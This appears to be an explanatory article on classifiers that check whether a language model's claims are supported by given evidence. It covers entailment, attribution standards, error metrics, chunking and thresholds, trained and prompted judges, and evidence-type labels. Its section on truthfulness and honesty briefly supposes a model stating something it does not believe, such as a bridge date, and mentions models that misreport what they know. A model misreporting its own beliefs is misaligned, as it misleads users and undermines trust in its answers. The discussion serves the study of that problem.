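# Classifiers that check whether a language model's answer is supported by evidence

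## What it means for an answer to be supported by evidence

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer questions from documents they are given, such as a company's accounts, a page of search results or a doctor's notes. Their answers can include claims that the documents don't support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. This favours plausible text but doesn't directly favour text that agrees with a given source. Checking every answer by hand is slow, so researchers and companies use a second model for much of the work. A support classifier is a model of any size that takes a claim from an answer and some evidence, and returns a label or a probability for whether the evidence supports the claim.

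Support classifiers are easy to confuse with two other tools. An evidence-type classifier labels the kind of evidence a passage offers (a study, an expert, an anecdote) but does not check whether that evidence exists or supports the claim. Retrieval-based fact checking starts with only a claim and searches for evidence, then usually judges whether that evidence supports the claim.

### A leaflet and four claims

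Suppose a leaflet about a village bridge contains two statements: the bridge opened in 1911, and it closed to lorries in 1987. The bridge actually opened in 1912, as parish records show. Someone gives the leaflet to a language model, asks about the bridge, and receives this answer: "The bridge, which crosses the river, opened in 1911. It closed to lorries in 1987 and is now closed to all traffic." The bridge does cross the river, and cars still use it.

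A claim is a statement in an answer that a reader can check separately, and an atomic claim states a single fact. The answer above contains four atomic claims. Evidence is the text that a reader checks a claim against. The user may supply it with the question, the answer may cite it, or a search may find it. In this example, the only evidence is the leaflet. A claim is supported if a reader who has only the evidence would be justified in concluding the whole claim. It is true if it matches the world, regardless of the evidence. The example includes every combination of supported or unsupported and true or false.

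| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the leaflet | It closed to lorries in 1987 | It opened in 1911 |
| Unsupported by the leaflet | It crosses the river | It is closed to all traffic |

A support label describes whether a particular text supports a claim, so changing the text can change the label. Adding the parish records to the evidence would remove the support for 1911, even though the claim and the bridge would be the same.

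Evidence contradicts a claim if it implies that the claim is false, as the leaflet does with "the bridge opened in 1920". A claim is unsupported if the evidence does not establish all of it. Language researchers usually distinguish three labels, which *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) defines in the conventional way. A text entails a statement if the statement is definitely correct given the text, contradicts it if it is definitely incorrect, and is neutral towards it otherwise. However, *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, notes that many fact-checking agencies mark a claim as refuted merely because nobody could find support for it. Its own annotators must label such claims "not enough evidence".

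Many support classifiers have only two labels, so "unsupported" includes contradicted claims. In the labelling prompt from *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a claim is "false" if the reference text contradicts it or does not support it well, or if the case is ambiguous. This scheme does not distinguish claims the source contradicts from claims it does not address, but it spares annotators some awkward decisions. For example, a leaflet might say that a crossing is "closed to lorries" without mentioning cars, while the claim is that it is closed to all traffic. A reader might take the leaflet to suggest that cars may cross, which would contradict the claim. With two labels, annotators do not have to settle this, because the claim is unsupported on either reading.

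Some sentences need no evidence, such as "Good question" or "I hope this helps", and schemes that label every sentence give them their own label. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model (a language model prompted to grade) to label each sentence of medical answers as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needed. One of the models tested gained more than ten per cent on supported sentences, while unsupported and not-needed sentences both became rarer. A rise in the supported share can therefore come partly from a drop in sentences that need no evidence. The judge prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) excludes filler and hedges from the start. It also excludes most negative claims ("X is not Y") unless the reference text directly contradicts them, on the ground that an absence cannot be verified at the level of a single claim.

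An answer is grounded if the given evidence supports every claim in it that needs evidence. The bridge answer is not grounded, because the leaflet supports only half of it. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) states the corresponding rule for a single statement and its atomic parts. A text that entails the statement must entail every part, and a text that contradicts the statement must contradict at least one part.

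### What a reader would be justified in inferring

Most of these labels come from research on textual entailment, which later work mostly calls natural language inference. Since 2005, researchers have run contests in which a system receives a text and a hypothesis and decides whether the text entails the hypothesis. The guidelines for one contest run by NIST, the American standards institute, *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), repeat the standard definition that a text entails a hypothesis if a human who reads the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may use background knowledge, but the text must contribute to the inference, so a hypothesis doesn't count as entailed just because everyone already knows it is true.

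Support is a looser relation than entailment in logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of entailment. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall" because the step would hold whatever "tall" and "thin" meant. "Tom is thin" semantically entails "Tom is not overweight" because, given what the words mean, the first cannot be true while the second is false.

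Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, argue that no definition of entailment as a strictly logical relation matches what annotators look for. Such a definition would accept some pairs of texts that should be rejected. A text that contradicts itself would entail everything, and a list of axioms would entail every theorem that follows from them, including theorems whose proofs hardly anyone could find. The definition would also exclude inferences that should count. Ordinary readers conclude from "There are Algerians in Paris" that there are Algerians in France, although Paris could in principle come to belong to another country. They also conclude from "Most of the passengers survived" that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived.

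Korman and colleagues correct three faults in the standard definition. First, anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" will infer that he is reading something, but the claim about lions doesn't support that, so the inference has to start from what the text asserts. Second, someone who reads that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath will not normally infer that Charles lacks a morbid fear of bathing, because the thought never comes up. He would be justified in inferring it, though, and that should be enough. Third, someone who reads that John entered a million-ticket raffle may justifiably infer that John most probably lost, but the text leaves open who won, so they drop "most likely" from the definition. On their definition, a text entails a hypothesis if typical readers would be justified in inferring from what the text asserts that the hypothesis is true, not just likely.

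The leaflet does not support the claim that the bridge crosses a river, because it would read the same if the bridge crossed a railway. A reader might well guess that the bridge crosses water, since most bridges do, but that guess comes from general knowledge about bridges rather than from the leaflet.

Under this definition, a reader can infer a claim from a text without believing either. For example, one may infer from "The moon is made of green cheese" that the moon is made of cheese. Similarly, the leaflet supports 1911 even for a reader who doubts that date after seeing the parish records. Extra text can also remove support. In the children's book *The Giving Tree*, the line "And the tree was happy" supports the claim that the tree was happy until the reader reaches the next line, "But not really." A classifier that sees only an extract may therefore give a label that is wrong for the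 full page. What readers may infer also depends on what they know. A New Zealander can infer from "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" that Rudd is from New Zealand, but most other people can't, so Korman and colleagues define entailment relative to a group of readers.

Two careful annotators can disagree about whether a text supports a claim without either making a mistake. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that some disagreement over entailment labels comes from real ambiguity in the language, though earlier work often treated it as noise. Annotators also usually assume, without saying so, that the text and the claim are about the same thing, which causes trouble when they aren't. For example, a date in a leaflet about one bridge neither supports nor contradicts a claim about the date of another. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested models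 on pairs that break this assumption. Both classifiers trained for the task and prompted language models often missed the mismatch and so wrongly labeled pairs as entailment or contradiction.

### The test of "according to"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a stricter standard for machine-written text, called "attributable to identified sources". The system has to supply a source P with its sentence s. The sentence passes if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, s".

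Many sentences in a conversation mean little by themselves, so the test applies to what they convey in context. For example, if a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, a system might reply "he was 25 years old". The claim to test is then that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) is enough to support it, because the test allows simple reasoning such as subtraction.

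Rashkin and colleagues first showed annotators the output without its source and asked whether they could understand it, since people who can see the source tend to forgive vague wording. The annotators then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the output. An output failed if it contained any unsupported detail, used misleading wording, or left out important context. For example, if a leaflet says that a bridge closed to lorries in 1987, the output "The bridge closed in 1987" would fail because it leaves out the lorries, even though the verb and the year come from the leaflet. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether the output was factual, which they wrote would take a separate measure of the source's quality.

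Other schemes are much more lenient. The judge prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) bars outside knowledge, as a strict test would, but it tells the judge to count partial support and to accept a claim if the document establishes its core. For example, an answer might claim that the bridge closed to lorries in 1987 after a collision. The leaflet supports the core of this claim but doesn't mention a collision, so the claim would probably pass under this prompt and certainly fail the test of Rashkin and colleagues. The definition of "supported" given above is also strict, because it requires evidence for the whole claim. Anyone who compares scores from two classifiers needs to know which standard each one applies.

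### Grounded, factual, truthful, honest

"Factual" is the most ambiguous of these words. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish accuracy with respect to a given context, or groundedness, from accuracy with respect to outside sources and general knowledge. The claim about 1911 is factual in the first sense but not the second. LLM-AggreFact, a public ranking of support classifiers, specifies the first sense by including the word "grounded" in its title, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Other work uses "factuality" alone for the same sense. For example, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* uses a prompt that defines "factuality", the quality to be rated, by the reference text alone. In a third, unrelated usage, a "factuality classifier" can also be a model that tells factual statements from opinions. Such a model would label "the bridge opened in 1911" factual and "the bridge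 is ugly" an opinion.

The term "hallucination" is no clearer. LLM-AggreFact remarks that people use it for many types of error, including statements that a source does not support and statements that are false. The river is a hallucination in the first sense, and 1911 is one in the second.

Truthfulness and honesty are properties of the system that answers. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define them, in their strongest form, by what must hold for every statement S:

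- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest system is therefore truthful if it is also undeluded, but it can state many falsehoods if it is deluded. A system that has no beliefs and never states anything is honest, undeluded and truthful. In practice, Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, especially those it should have been able to recognise.

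A model that repeats "1911" from the leaflet has stated a falsehood, so in the strong sense it is not truthful. Whether it is honest depends on what, if anything, it believes about the bridge. If it had learned the date 1912 in training and wrote "1911" only because its instructions confined it to the leaflet, the bare sentence would be grounded but dishonest, whereas "according to the leaflet, it opened in 1911" would be neither false nor dishonest. Nobody can tell from the bare sentence alone whether the model is being honest. *Representation Engineering* (2023) points out that the usual tests of truthfulness check only whether outputs are correct, so they do not distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that misreports it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot tell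 what a model takes to be true.

A support label measures whether the evidence supports each claim in an answer. Showing that a supported claim is also true requires a separate argument. For example, *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), which checks whether the steps of a model's written reasoning support one another, states that its labels are not judgments of external factual correctness.

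### Counting a classifier's errors

Researchers evaluate a support classifier by comparing its labels with those human annotators gave the same claims.

| | Classifier: supported | Classifier: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: supported | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Annotators: unsupported | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The true-positive rate is the share of supported claims that the classifier labels supported, here 76/80, or 95%. The true-negative rate is the share of unsupported claims that it labels unsupported, here 12/20, or 60%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two rates, 77.5%. The false-verification rate is the share of unsupported claims that the classifier labels supported, here 8/20, or 40%, which equals one minus the true-negative rate.

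In terms like "true positive", "true" means that the classifier agrees with the annotators about whether the evidence supports the claim. A classifier that marks the claim about 1911 as supported scores a true positive, even though the claim is false.

Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that agree, is 88% in the table, but a classifier that passed every claim without checking it would reach 80%. That classifier's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as for coin-tossing, which is why evaluations such as *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) report balanced accuracy for support judgements. The false-verification rate is also different from the share of passed claims that are unsupported. That share is 8 out of 84 here, or about 10%, and it depends on the mix of claims. With 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims and the same two rates, it would be about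 30%.

A judge model can agree with human annotators on most answers and still pass most of the ungrounded ones. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each of their judge models, all from 2024, using whole answers, about 87% of which human annotators had found grounded. With one prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the annotators on 85% of the answers, roughly what it would have scored by passing everything. It passed 89% of the ungrounded answers, and its balanced accuracy works out to 55%. Jacovi and colleagues chose another prompt, with which agreement was slightly lower, at 83.5%, but the model passed only 45% of the ungrounded answers and its balanced accuracy rose to 72%.

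## How a support classifier reaches its label

A support classifier scores one claim against one piece of text at a time. Answers usually contain many claims, though, and evidence can run to many pages, so the full procedure is longer:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself.
3. Drop whatever nobody could check.
4. Divide long evidence into chunks.
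5. Score each claim against each chunk.
6. Keep each claim's highest score.
7. Apply a threshold to turn that score into a label.
8. Combine the claim labels into a label for the answer.

Many systems skip some of these steps, which affects what their labels mean.

### From an answer to a list of claims

The simplest way to split an answer is to treat each sentence as a claim, but one sentence can state several facts. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, give the example of a machine-written summary of an interview, which states that some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. This sentence contains four atomic claims, because it gives the airlines' view and the experts' disagreement on both weather and labour. In the interview, the expert says "Weather, I understand" and criticises the airlines only over labour. The claim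 that experts disagree about weather is therefore unsupported, which makes the whole sentence unsupported.

A language model usually splits the answer into claims, guided by a few worked examples in its prompt. Tang and colleagues adapted a prompt with six example sentences, two of which have flawed splits. One split drops "almost" from a sentence about a parkway that opened after "almost two decades" of requests, so the classifier would check a slightly different claim from the one in the answer. The other includes the claim "The most significant of these is in Germany", which nobody can check without knowing what "these" are.

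Decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that it stands alone, deals with the second problem. In the bridge answer, "It closed to lorries in 1987" becomes "The bridge closed to lorries in 1987". Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims using the text before each one, adding as little as possible. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. The rewriting did not make the classifiers' labels more accurate, perhaps because a classifier can often infer what "it" refers to when the evidence is about the same subject. That inference may be wrong if the evidence is about a different bridge. Tang and colleagues still expect rewriting to matter when a system has to search for its evidence, since a search for "it closed in 1987" is unlikely to find the right page.

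The next step removes greetings, opinions and anything else that evidence can't settle. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe their company's checker, which lists opinions and forecasts in its reports but doesn't score them. Mistakes at this step are easy to miss because a claim mistaken for an opinion never gets checked. For example, "The bridge is unsafe" could be a driver's opinion or a claim about an engineer's findings.

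Splitting sentences into claims also takes more computation. Tang and colleagues cite a set of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 atomic claims, so checking every claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. In their own tests, splitting sentences took two to four times as much computation without consistently improving accuracy, so they recommend scoring whole sentences. However, a single "unsupported" label on the airline sentence doesn't show which of its four parts is unsupported.

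### Chunks and the highest score

Entailment models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences and can go badly wrong on longer texts. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a short document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the document does not support. Given both texts whole, an entailment model put the probability that the document entailed the summary at 0.91. The unsupported sentence never scored above 0.04 when the model compared one sentence from each text at a time.

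Systems therefore divide the evidence D into chunks D₁ to Dₙ. If M(Dᵢ, c) is the score for claim c against chunk Dᵢ alone, the usual score for the claim against all of the evidence is the maximum:

S(c) = max { M(D₁, c), M(D₂, c), …, M(Dₙ, c) }

The reasoning is that one good passage is enough to support a claim, and chunks about something else shouldn't count against the claim.

This rule fails when a claim joins facts from two chunks. Suppose the leaflet gives the bridge's opening date on its first page and the lorry closure on its second, and each page is a chunk. Together the pages support the claim "The bridge closed to lorries 76 years after it opened", since 1987 − 1911 = 76, but neither page does so alone. A good scorer might give 0.08 for the first page and 0.11 for the second, so the maximum is 0.11 and the claim fails. A more accurate scorer would make this error more likely, because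 it would more reliably give each page a low score. Given both pages together, the same scorer might return 0.93.

Splitting a claim helps only when its parts can be checked separately. "The bridge opened in 1911 and closed to lorries in 1987" divides into two claims, each supported by its own page. The claim about 76 years states a single fact, so it can't be divided. Tang and colleagues assume that one document is enough to check each supported claim. They suggest joining several documents into one input when one isn't enough, though they didn't need to do this for the datasets they studied.

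Larger chunks also help, because they are less likely to separate facts that belong together. *SummaC* originally divided documents into sentences. Tang and colleagues used paragraphs when they ran it on their test claims, because most of the claims required reasoning across several sentences. Their own models take chunks of about 400 or 500 tokens (words or parts of words).

The maximum has two other weaknesses. First, it depends on a single score, so every extra chunk adds another chance for a mistake. If each irrelevant chunk had a 2% chance of wrongly getting a high score, and these errors were independent, at least one of 50 irrelevant chunks would get a high score about 64% of the time. Second, a chunk that takes support away can't lower the maximum. If a correction slip in the leaflet reads "for 1911 read 1912", the first page still supports 1911 when read alone, so the maximum stays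 high.

### Thresholds and the label for the whole answer

A classifier with threshold t labels a claim c supported if its score S(c) is greater than t. Tang and colleagues set t at the midpoint of each classifier's range, which is 0.5 for most, to avoid tuning it for each new use. Small changes to t had little effect in their tests because most classifiers gave scores near the top or bottom of the range. LLM-AggreFact still recommends trying different thresholds in practice.

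The rule for combining claim scores can matter more than the threshold. Under the earlier definition of "grounded", one unsupported claim fails an answer, so the answer's score is its lowest claim score. *RankJudge* uses a similar rule to build its test conversations. It keeps a pair of conversations only if every factual claim by the assistant is grounded, except in the one turn with a deliberate flaw.

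Other systems take the mean. In the example from Laban and colleagues, the three summary sentences have highest scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.67, which would pass a threshold of 0.5 even though one of the three sentences is unsupported. The mean is useful for ranking summaries, but a high mean does not show that an answer is grounded.

The bridge answer shows how these choices interact. Splitting and rewriting it produces four claims, all checkable. The scores below are invented.

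| Claim | Page 1 (opening) | Page 2 (lorries) | Highest | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge crosses the river | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.62 | supported | unsupported |
| The bridge opened in 1911 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 | supported | supported |
| The bridge closed to lorries in 1987 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.76 | supported | unsupported |
| The bridge is now closed to all traffic | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.35 | unsupported | unsupported |

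The leaflet supports only the second and third claims. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier passes both, but it also passes the claim about the river, perhaps because bridges usually cross rivers. With a threshold of 0.8, it rejects the river claim but also the claim about lorries, which the leaflet supports. Balanced accuracy is 75% at both thresholds, but raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the false-verification rate from 50% to zero. Someone who wants to catch unsupported claims would choose 0.8 and accept more false alarms.

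If every claim has to pass, the answer fails at both thresholds. The four scores average about 0.68, so a system that averages them would pass the answer at 0.5 and fail it at 0.8. If the answer had stopped after "1987", the lowest score would be 0.62, and even a system that requires every claim to pass would wrongly pass it at 0.5.

### Entailment models

The oldest scorers still in common use are entailment models, which learn from large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled. For each pair, the model returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral, which add up to one. In *SummaC*, Laban and colleagues ran an existing model of this kind on every pair of document sentence and summary sentence, and arranged the entailment probabilities in a grid. The simpler version of *SummaC* takes the highest value for each summary sentence and averages those values, with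 no further training.

Laban and colleagues designed their second version to depend less on one extreme score. It counts how many document sentences fall into each band of scores. In their example, the first summary sentence scored 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 against the four document sentences. With five equal bands, the counts from the lowest band to the highest are 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. A small trained layer then turns the counts into one score. The actual system uses 50 bands, so the layer has few weights and needed only 10,000 training examples.

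AlignScore, a scorer from 2023, keeps the maximum and the mean but uses a model trained on a wider range of tasks. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore's developers converted data from seven language tasks, including question answering, paraphrase and fact verification, into pairs of a context and a claim, and trained the model to predict whether the two were aligned. AlignScore splits the evidence into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, so unlike the original *SummaC*, it can use several neighbouring sentences at once.

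### Small models trained on synthetic claims

Tang and colleagues argue that earlier specialised scorers overlook some of the facts in a sentence and struggle when the evidence for a fact is spread over several sentences. Existing training data contained few examples of either problem, and paying people to label real errors is expensive, so Tang and colleagues had language models write examples in which a claim needs support from several sentences.

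Their first method starts from a claim in Wikipedia. One claim stated that over 5,000 members of a caravan of migrants were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000. The method has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic claims, here the number of people and the capacity.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each atomic claim that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence can say that the stadium used to hold 1,500 and the other that renovations doubled this.
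3. GPT-4 writes a news-style passage that includes all of these sentences but does not state the conclusion. The passage and the claim make a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes the passage again with one sentence missing. Without the renovations, nothing in the passage establishes a capacity of 3,000, so this makes an unsupported example.
5. The atomic claims, separately and in combination, are paired with each passage. The passage without the renovations still supports the number of people, but it supports neither the capacity nor the full claim.

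Step 4 often fails because the remaining sentences still support the claim. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check for this and discarded 53% of the passages from the step. In the finished data, the same claim appears with both labels, and so does the same passage. A model therefore can't learn to recognise support from the style of either text alone and has to compare the two.

The second method starts from news articles, so the model also learns from documents people wrote. Tang and colleagues divided each article into three parts and had GPT-4 summarise each one in a sentence of at most 15 words. They then deleted one sentence at a time from each part, and GPT-4 judged which atomic claims in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also paired each summary with the other two parts of the article, which sometimes support it in different words.

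The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues combined these with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset to train their largest model, which has 770 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a general chatbot. The labels are imperfect. Three of the researchers checked 80 examples and, after resolving their disagreements, agreed with the automatic label on about four in five. Because GPT-4 assigned most of the labels, the small model is trained to reproduce GPT-4's standard for what counts as support.

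Later developers have adapted this method to particular fields. In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) made examples for finance by editing documents that supported a claim. They deleted the evidence, inserted a conflicting detail, altered a value or moved a figure to the wrong year or company. They then trained a model with seven billion parameters to answer "yes" or "no". Its score is the probability it gives to "yes" as its next word, so a text-generating model can still produce a number to compare with the threshold.

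### Language models given instructions

A general language model can do the same job without special training if its prompt contains the evidence, the claim and an instruction. Researchers call this zero-shot if the prompt includes no worked examples. Tang and colleagues use a zero-shot prompt that defines a claim as consistent with a document if "all information presented in the claim is substantiated by the document", and requires the model to answer "yes" or "no".

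A prompt can also include worked examples, such as one showing that a leaflet mentioning only lorries doesn't support a claim about all traffic. Examples can clarify a boundary that is hard to put into words, but the model may also copy mistakes in them, as the parkway case shows.

A third option is to have the model write out its reasoning before the label. In principle, this helps with claims like the one about 76 years, where the model has to find two dates and subtract. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) found no dependable benefit for one large judge on two multilingual benchmarks. Reasoning slightly lowered its average balanced accuracy on one and left it almost unchanged on the other. They also tried giving the judge the human annotators' guidelines, having several models debate, and using checklists. In their own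 method, the judge rates each text from 1 to 10 on a fixed set of questions, and a small network trained on English labels turns the ratings into a verdict, whatever language the text is in.

A judge can also label several claims at once. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 label every sentence of a summary in a single reply when the sentences shared one source document. This cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72 with about the same accuracy. The saving mostly disappears when each claim has its own evidence.

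### What the instruction has to settle

Two judges with the same model and evidence can give different labels because their instructions set different standards. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) includes a detailed prompt used with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt tells the model to count a claim as supported if the evidence "explicitly states or directly entails every materially important part of the claim". It also lists reasons for rejecting a claim, such as a wrong date or too broad a scope.

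One of the synthetic examples from Tang and colleagues claims that a woman married in the village of Spean Bridge, but the passage says only that the couple lived there after the wedding. They call the inference reasonable, though it is not certain. Under the wording "directly entails", a classifier should probably reject the claim. The prompt they used to check their training data is looser and accepts a claim that is "fully entailed, or implied, by the source".

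**Background knowledge.** The prompt from Do Rosario and Atef includes the sentence "Do not use outside knowledge." This is meant to stop a judge from accepting the claim about the river based on outside knowledge of the bridge, or rejecting 1911 because outside knowledge gives the date as 1912. Taken literally, it would also bar the earlier inference from Algerians in Paris to Algerians in France, which depends on knowing that Paris is in France. A clearer instruction would allow common knowledge that helps interpret the evidence but forbid using knowledge in place of the evidence.

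The prompt rejects claims that are "numerically wrong" but doesn't say how much rounding to allow, so each judge has to choose its own tolerance. If a leaflet gives the length of a bridge as 148 metres, one judge might accept "the bridge is 150 metres long" as supported and another might reject it. The tolerance should probably depend on the use, because a difference that is harmless in a tourist guide could matter in an engineering report.

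**Partial support.** The phrase "materially important" allows small additions, and the judge has to decide which are small. The list of reasons for rejection limits which additions can pass, because it includes unsupported causes and details. The claim that the bridge closed to lorries after a collision would therefore fail here, though it would probably pass under the lenient prompt described earlier.

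Small differences in prompt wording can also make a comparison unfair. Before publishing their comparison of Astra with a second system, do Rosario and Atef found that only the second system's instructions listed wrong entities as a reason to reject a claim. They corrected Astra's prompt and repeated its runs.

### Decision models

That second system was TypeSafe's Jev, a decision model, a type that several companies released in 2026. Hobbs and Hinson also list Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and Bespoke Labs' Nimble. A decision model receives a question with a fixed list of possible answers. It returns one of them and a probability for each answer on the list, without writing any text.

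To check support, Do Rosario and Atef sent Jev the claim and the evidence as separate fields, along with the options "supported" and "not supported" and a description of what each means. Entailment models and MiniCheck can answer only the question they were trained on, whereas the user gives a decision model its question and criteria. The wording of the criteria therefore matters as much as it does for a prompted judge.

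The main attraction of a decision model is its low price. Checking a thousand claims costs about five cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra, according to estimates by Do Rosario and Atef, whose company sells claim verification. A decision model also always gives a probability, which prompted judges often don't. Developers can read the probability of the word "supported" from some language models, as Sharma and colleagues did with "yes", but Astra's provider does not release these probabilities. A developer could ask Astra to state its confidence in words, but Do Rosario and Atef treat that as a different quantity and refuse to compare it with a decision model's probability.

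A decision model's probabilities still need to be checked against human labels. Among claims to which Jev assigned about a 5% probability of support, annotators had found 29% to be supported. A threshold of 0.8 therefore does not guarantee that at least 80% of the claims just above it are supported.

### Panels and cascades

A panel combines several models' answers about the same claim. Hobbs and Hinson use two decision models and one general language model, from different providers. Their system breaks the claim into parts, asks the models a question with a fixed set of answers about each part, and stores every answer so that a reviewer can trace the verdict.

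The system starts from even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies them by a factor for each answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model's "yes" is four times as likely for a supported claim as for an unsupported one, and another's is three times as likely. If both answer "yes", the odds rise from 1:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 92%. The system caps each factor so that no single answer can decide the result, and it counts evidence with a shared origin only once.

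Multiplying the factors this way is correct only if the models make their mistakes independently, and models from different companies may not. In the comparison by Do Rosario and Atef, Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of 495 claims, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Some of those 66 may be mistakes in the human labels, but agreement between two models is still weaker evidence than multiplying the factors implies.

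The panel also treats the two kinds of error differently, since it counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. This protects supported claims from one overly strict model, but it means the panel can miss a real error that only one model detects. Hobbs and Hinson found both effects when they compared the panel with its strictest model.

In a cascade, a cheap model checks every claim, and an expensive one checks only those on which the cheap model has low confidence. In their simulation of a cascade, Do Rosario and Atef used Jev as the cheap model and Astra as the expensive one. If p is Jev's probability that a claim is supported, Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. With a cut-off of 0.8, the cascade uses Jev's label when Jev's confidence reaches the cut-off and Astra's label otherwise. If the bridge scores above came from Jev, the cascade would accept its label for the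 1911 claim and send the other three claims to Astra. The claim about all traffic, for example, has a score of 0.35, so Jev's confidence would be 0.65.

On average, the simulated cascade sent about 30% of claims to Astra and cost $2.92 per thousand claims, roughly a third of the price of using Astra for every claim. It isn't clear that Jev's confidence was a good guide to which claims needed a second check. Do Rosario and Atef tried choosing a similar share of claims at random, which saved about as much, and they had too few claims to establish any difference in accuracy. A cascade also can't correct the cheap model's confident mistakes, because those claims never reach the expensive one.

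## Classifiers that label the kind of evidence an answer offers

An evidence-type classifier labels the kind of evidence a passage offers for its claim. Unlike a support classifier, it reads only that passage. If an answer argues that the village bridge should stay closed to lorries because a survey found cracks in it, the classifier can label the evidence "study" without seeing the survey.

These labels come from argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments from text, where "evidence" and "claim" don't have their familiar meanings. Evidence is the reason a passage gives, so it is part of the passage. A claim is a standpoint in a debate, such as "performance-enhancing drugs harm athletes", and is often broader than an atomic claim.

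### Study, expert, anecdote and two later additions

*Show Me Your Evidence* (Rinott, Dankin and colleagues, 2015), part of an IBM project to help people debate, defines three types of evidence: study, expert and anecdotal. *A Dataset of Sustainable Diet Arguments on Twitter* (Hansen and Hershcovich, 2022) keeps these and adds "fact" and "normative" because tweets often argue without citing a source. The first three examples in the table come from the 2015 paper and the others from the 2022 paper.

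| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Results of a quantitative analysis, given as numbers or conclusions | A 2006 study of 320 athletes found more mood disorders among steroid users than in a control group |
| Expert | Testimony from a person or body with known expertise or authority on the topic | The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes androgenic steroids as probably carcinogenic |
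| Anecdotal | An episode centred on individuals or tied to a place or time | An Olympic champion had several miscarriages after taking drugs |
| Fact | A piece of information with no clear source, whether or not it is true | McDonald's produces 1.5 million tonnes of food packaging |
| Normative | A belief or value that the author holds | It is morally wrong to cause animals pain for food |
| No evidence | Nothing that bears on the topic | Give your children healthy food to avoid the "dad bod" |

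Rinott and colleagues collected their examples from 547 Wikipedia articles, following a procedure introduced in *A Benchmark Dataset for Automatic Detection of Claims and Evidence* (Aharoni, Polnarov and colleagues, 2014). Five annotators marked passages that supported a given claim. Another five confirmed or rejected each passage and chose one or more types for it. The part of the data used for training and testing has 3,057 passages, of which 1,896 count as expert evidence, 1,018 as studies and 382 as anecdotes. Rinott and colleagues don't report a coefficient for how well the annotators agreed.

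Each type of evidence has its own classifier, which adds up weighted clues. For expert evidence, the clues include words such as "economist" and "court", and a mention of a person or organisation followed within ten words by a verb like "believe". A second classifier judges whether the passage supports the claim, because a passage can look like a study and still be irrelevant. For example, the UN's estimate that over 50 million people regularly use heroin, cocaine and synthetic drugs doesn't show that doping harms athletes.

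The full system ranks passages for each claim. Its score is one divided by the rank of the first correct passage, averaged over claims, so a system that always put the first correct passage second would score 0.5. For claims that had evidence of the given type, the scores were 0.41 for expert evidence, 0.37 for studies and 0.18 for anecdotes. A passage counted as correct only if it supported the claim and began and ended at the right sentences. These scores therefore measure how well the system finds evidence rather than how accurately it labels the type.

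### How well people and classifiers agree on the type

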